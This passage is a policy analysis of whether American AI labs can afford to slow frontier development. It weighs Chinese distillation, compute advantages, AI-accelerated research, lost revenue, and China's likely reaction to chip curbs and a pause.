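*America First* points out that two common beliefs, sometimes held by the same people, are in tension. One is that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down, and the other is that Chinese labs progress by copying American models. If the second is true, slowing the development of American models might slow progress everywhere, even without a treaty.

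Chinese labs dispute the second belief. Moonshot told Chinese media that architectural changes, not distillation, had improved Kimi K3, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But a lab in Moonshot's position would deny that distillation was responsible even if it were.

Recent delays are better evidence. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an insider who blames this partly on increasingly effective defences against distillation. These defences have slowed Moonshot too. Z.ai was still able to release GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, on 23 November. The sources are anonymous, and a lab that is late has an interest in blaming somebody else.

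Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing access to American models' outputs hurts post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so it slows intermediate updates first. Losing rented compute, he said, hurts the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, an American release delay would mostly slow Chinese updates, and China's next flagships would depend more on chips. The Business Times reports that if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more, with Kimi K4 arriving around the middle of 2027.

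Copying may also be hard to stop. ChinaTalk cites research in which developers trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on those reconstructions. A lab that hides its model's reasoning but keeps selling the model therefore still gives followers material to train on. Not releasing the model is a stronger defence, although spies could still steal it. Parrack notes that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state, and lists time to fix this as one benefit of pacing.

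### When AI does the research, does a small lead become decisive?

A seven-month lead might matter far more later than it does now. If AI systems start building their successors, the first lab to reach that point could pull away so fast that nobody catches up. In that case, using up the lead just beforehand would be a terrible mistake. This is the most serious version of the objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) and in President Trump's reply to Amodei that whoever wins AI wins.

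There are some signs of such an acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago. But IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, and that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

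Parrack replies that automated research depends on compute, where the American advantage is largest. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't divide neatly among many workers, so he estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. By the same rule, an American lab that gave up half its research compute would still work about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese rival. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and then regain it.

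The history of the gap weakens this argument. If American labs did research 1.9 times as fast, China should have fallen steadily further behind, but the gap has fluctuated around seven months since 2023. Copying presumably cancelled much of the advantage. In that case, Parrack's plan works only if labs can prevent more copying. He agrees that the lead isn't reliable while other countries can reduce it through theft or distillation.

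Parrack also considers what would happen if China could pool its compute and the United States couldn't. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into a single research programme. If the United States matched that programme once, it would have 8.5 of its nine units left for other uses, which by Parrack's figure is 17 times what China would have left. If four rival American labs each matched it, the United States would have seven units left, or 14 times as much as China. Competition among American labs would therefore waste some of the country's compute advantage, but not all of it.

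Others doubt that a lead is worth as much as its defenders assume. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead. It isn't clear how a marginal advantage in one model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. A lead in building such a system is worth having only if the leader can control the result, and the purpose of the extra time is to learn how.

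Parrack adds that rushing may not be faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lab that avoided those setbacks by working more steadily might lose little time overall.

### Who pays for waiting?

Holding models back reduces the revenue that labs use to buy the chips that produce their lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei wrote the same month that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June. If lost sales left the American labs with a quarter less compute, the lead over China would shrink by another 1.3 months.

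Delaying releases would directly reduce sales. ChinaTalk accepts that American labs would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs. That seems right if every American lab holds back equally, because the models already on sale would remain better than the Chinese ones, at least at first. Capping research instead could even increase sales, because it would free chips for serving customers.

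Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its pause, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It also notes that the products customers pay for arrived on schedule. A six-month hold on a flagship would test investors much more.

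### How might China respond?

Most of the calculations above assume that China continues at full speed. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about AI in the two countries. If he is right, those calculations overstate the lead the United States needs.

China's first reaction was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. The accusation is partly accurate, because Amodei wants to deny China chips while American labs slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose. Mowshowitz agrees with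 him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Denying chips to China lengthens the American lead now but may shorten it later. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the new US rules are putting acute pressure on Chinese developers and could speed up their move to domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the United States will have less power to slow China down, and any lead it uses up by slowing its own labs will be harder to rebuild.

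The AI Futures Project hopes that an American pause would persuade China to negotiate, but China would have to believe the pause was real. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the new one, so Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor signal to anyone. Amodei's embedded evaluators could confirm such a delay to other American labs, but Beijing would need evidence from somebody it trusts.
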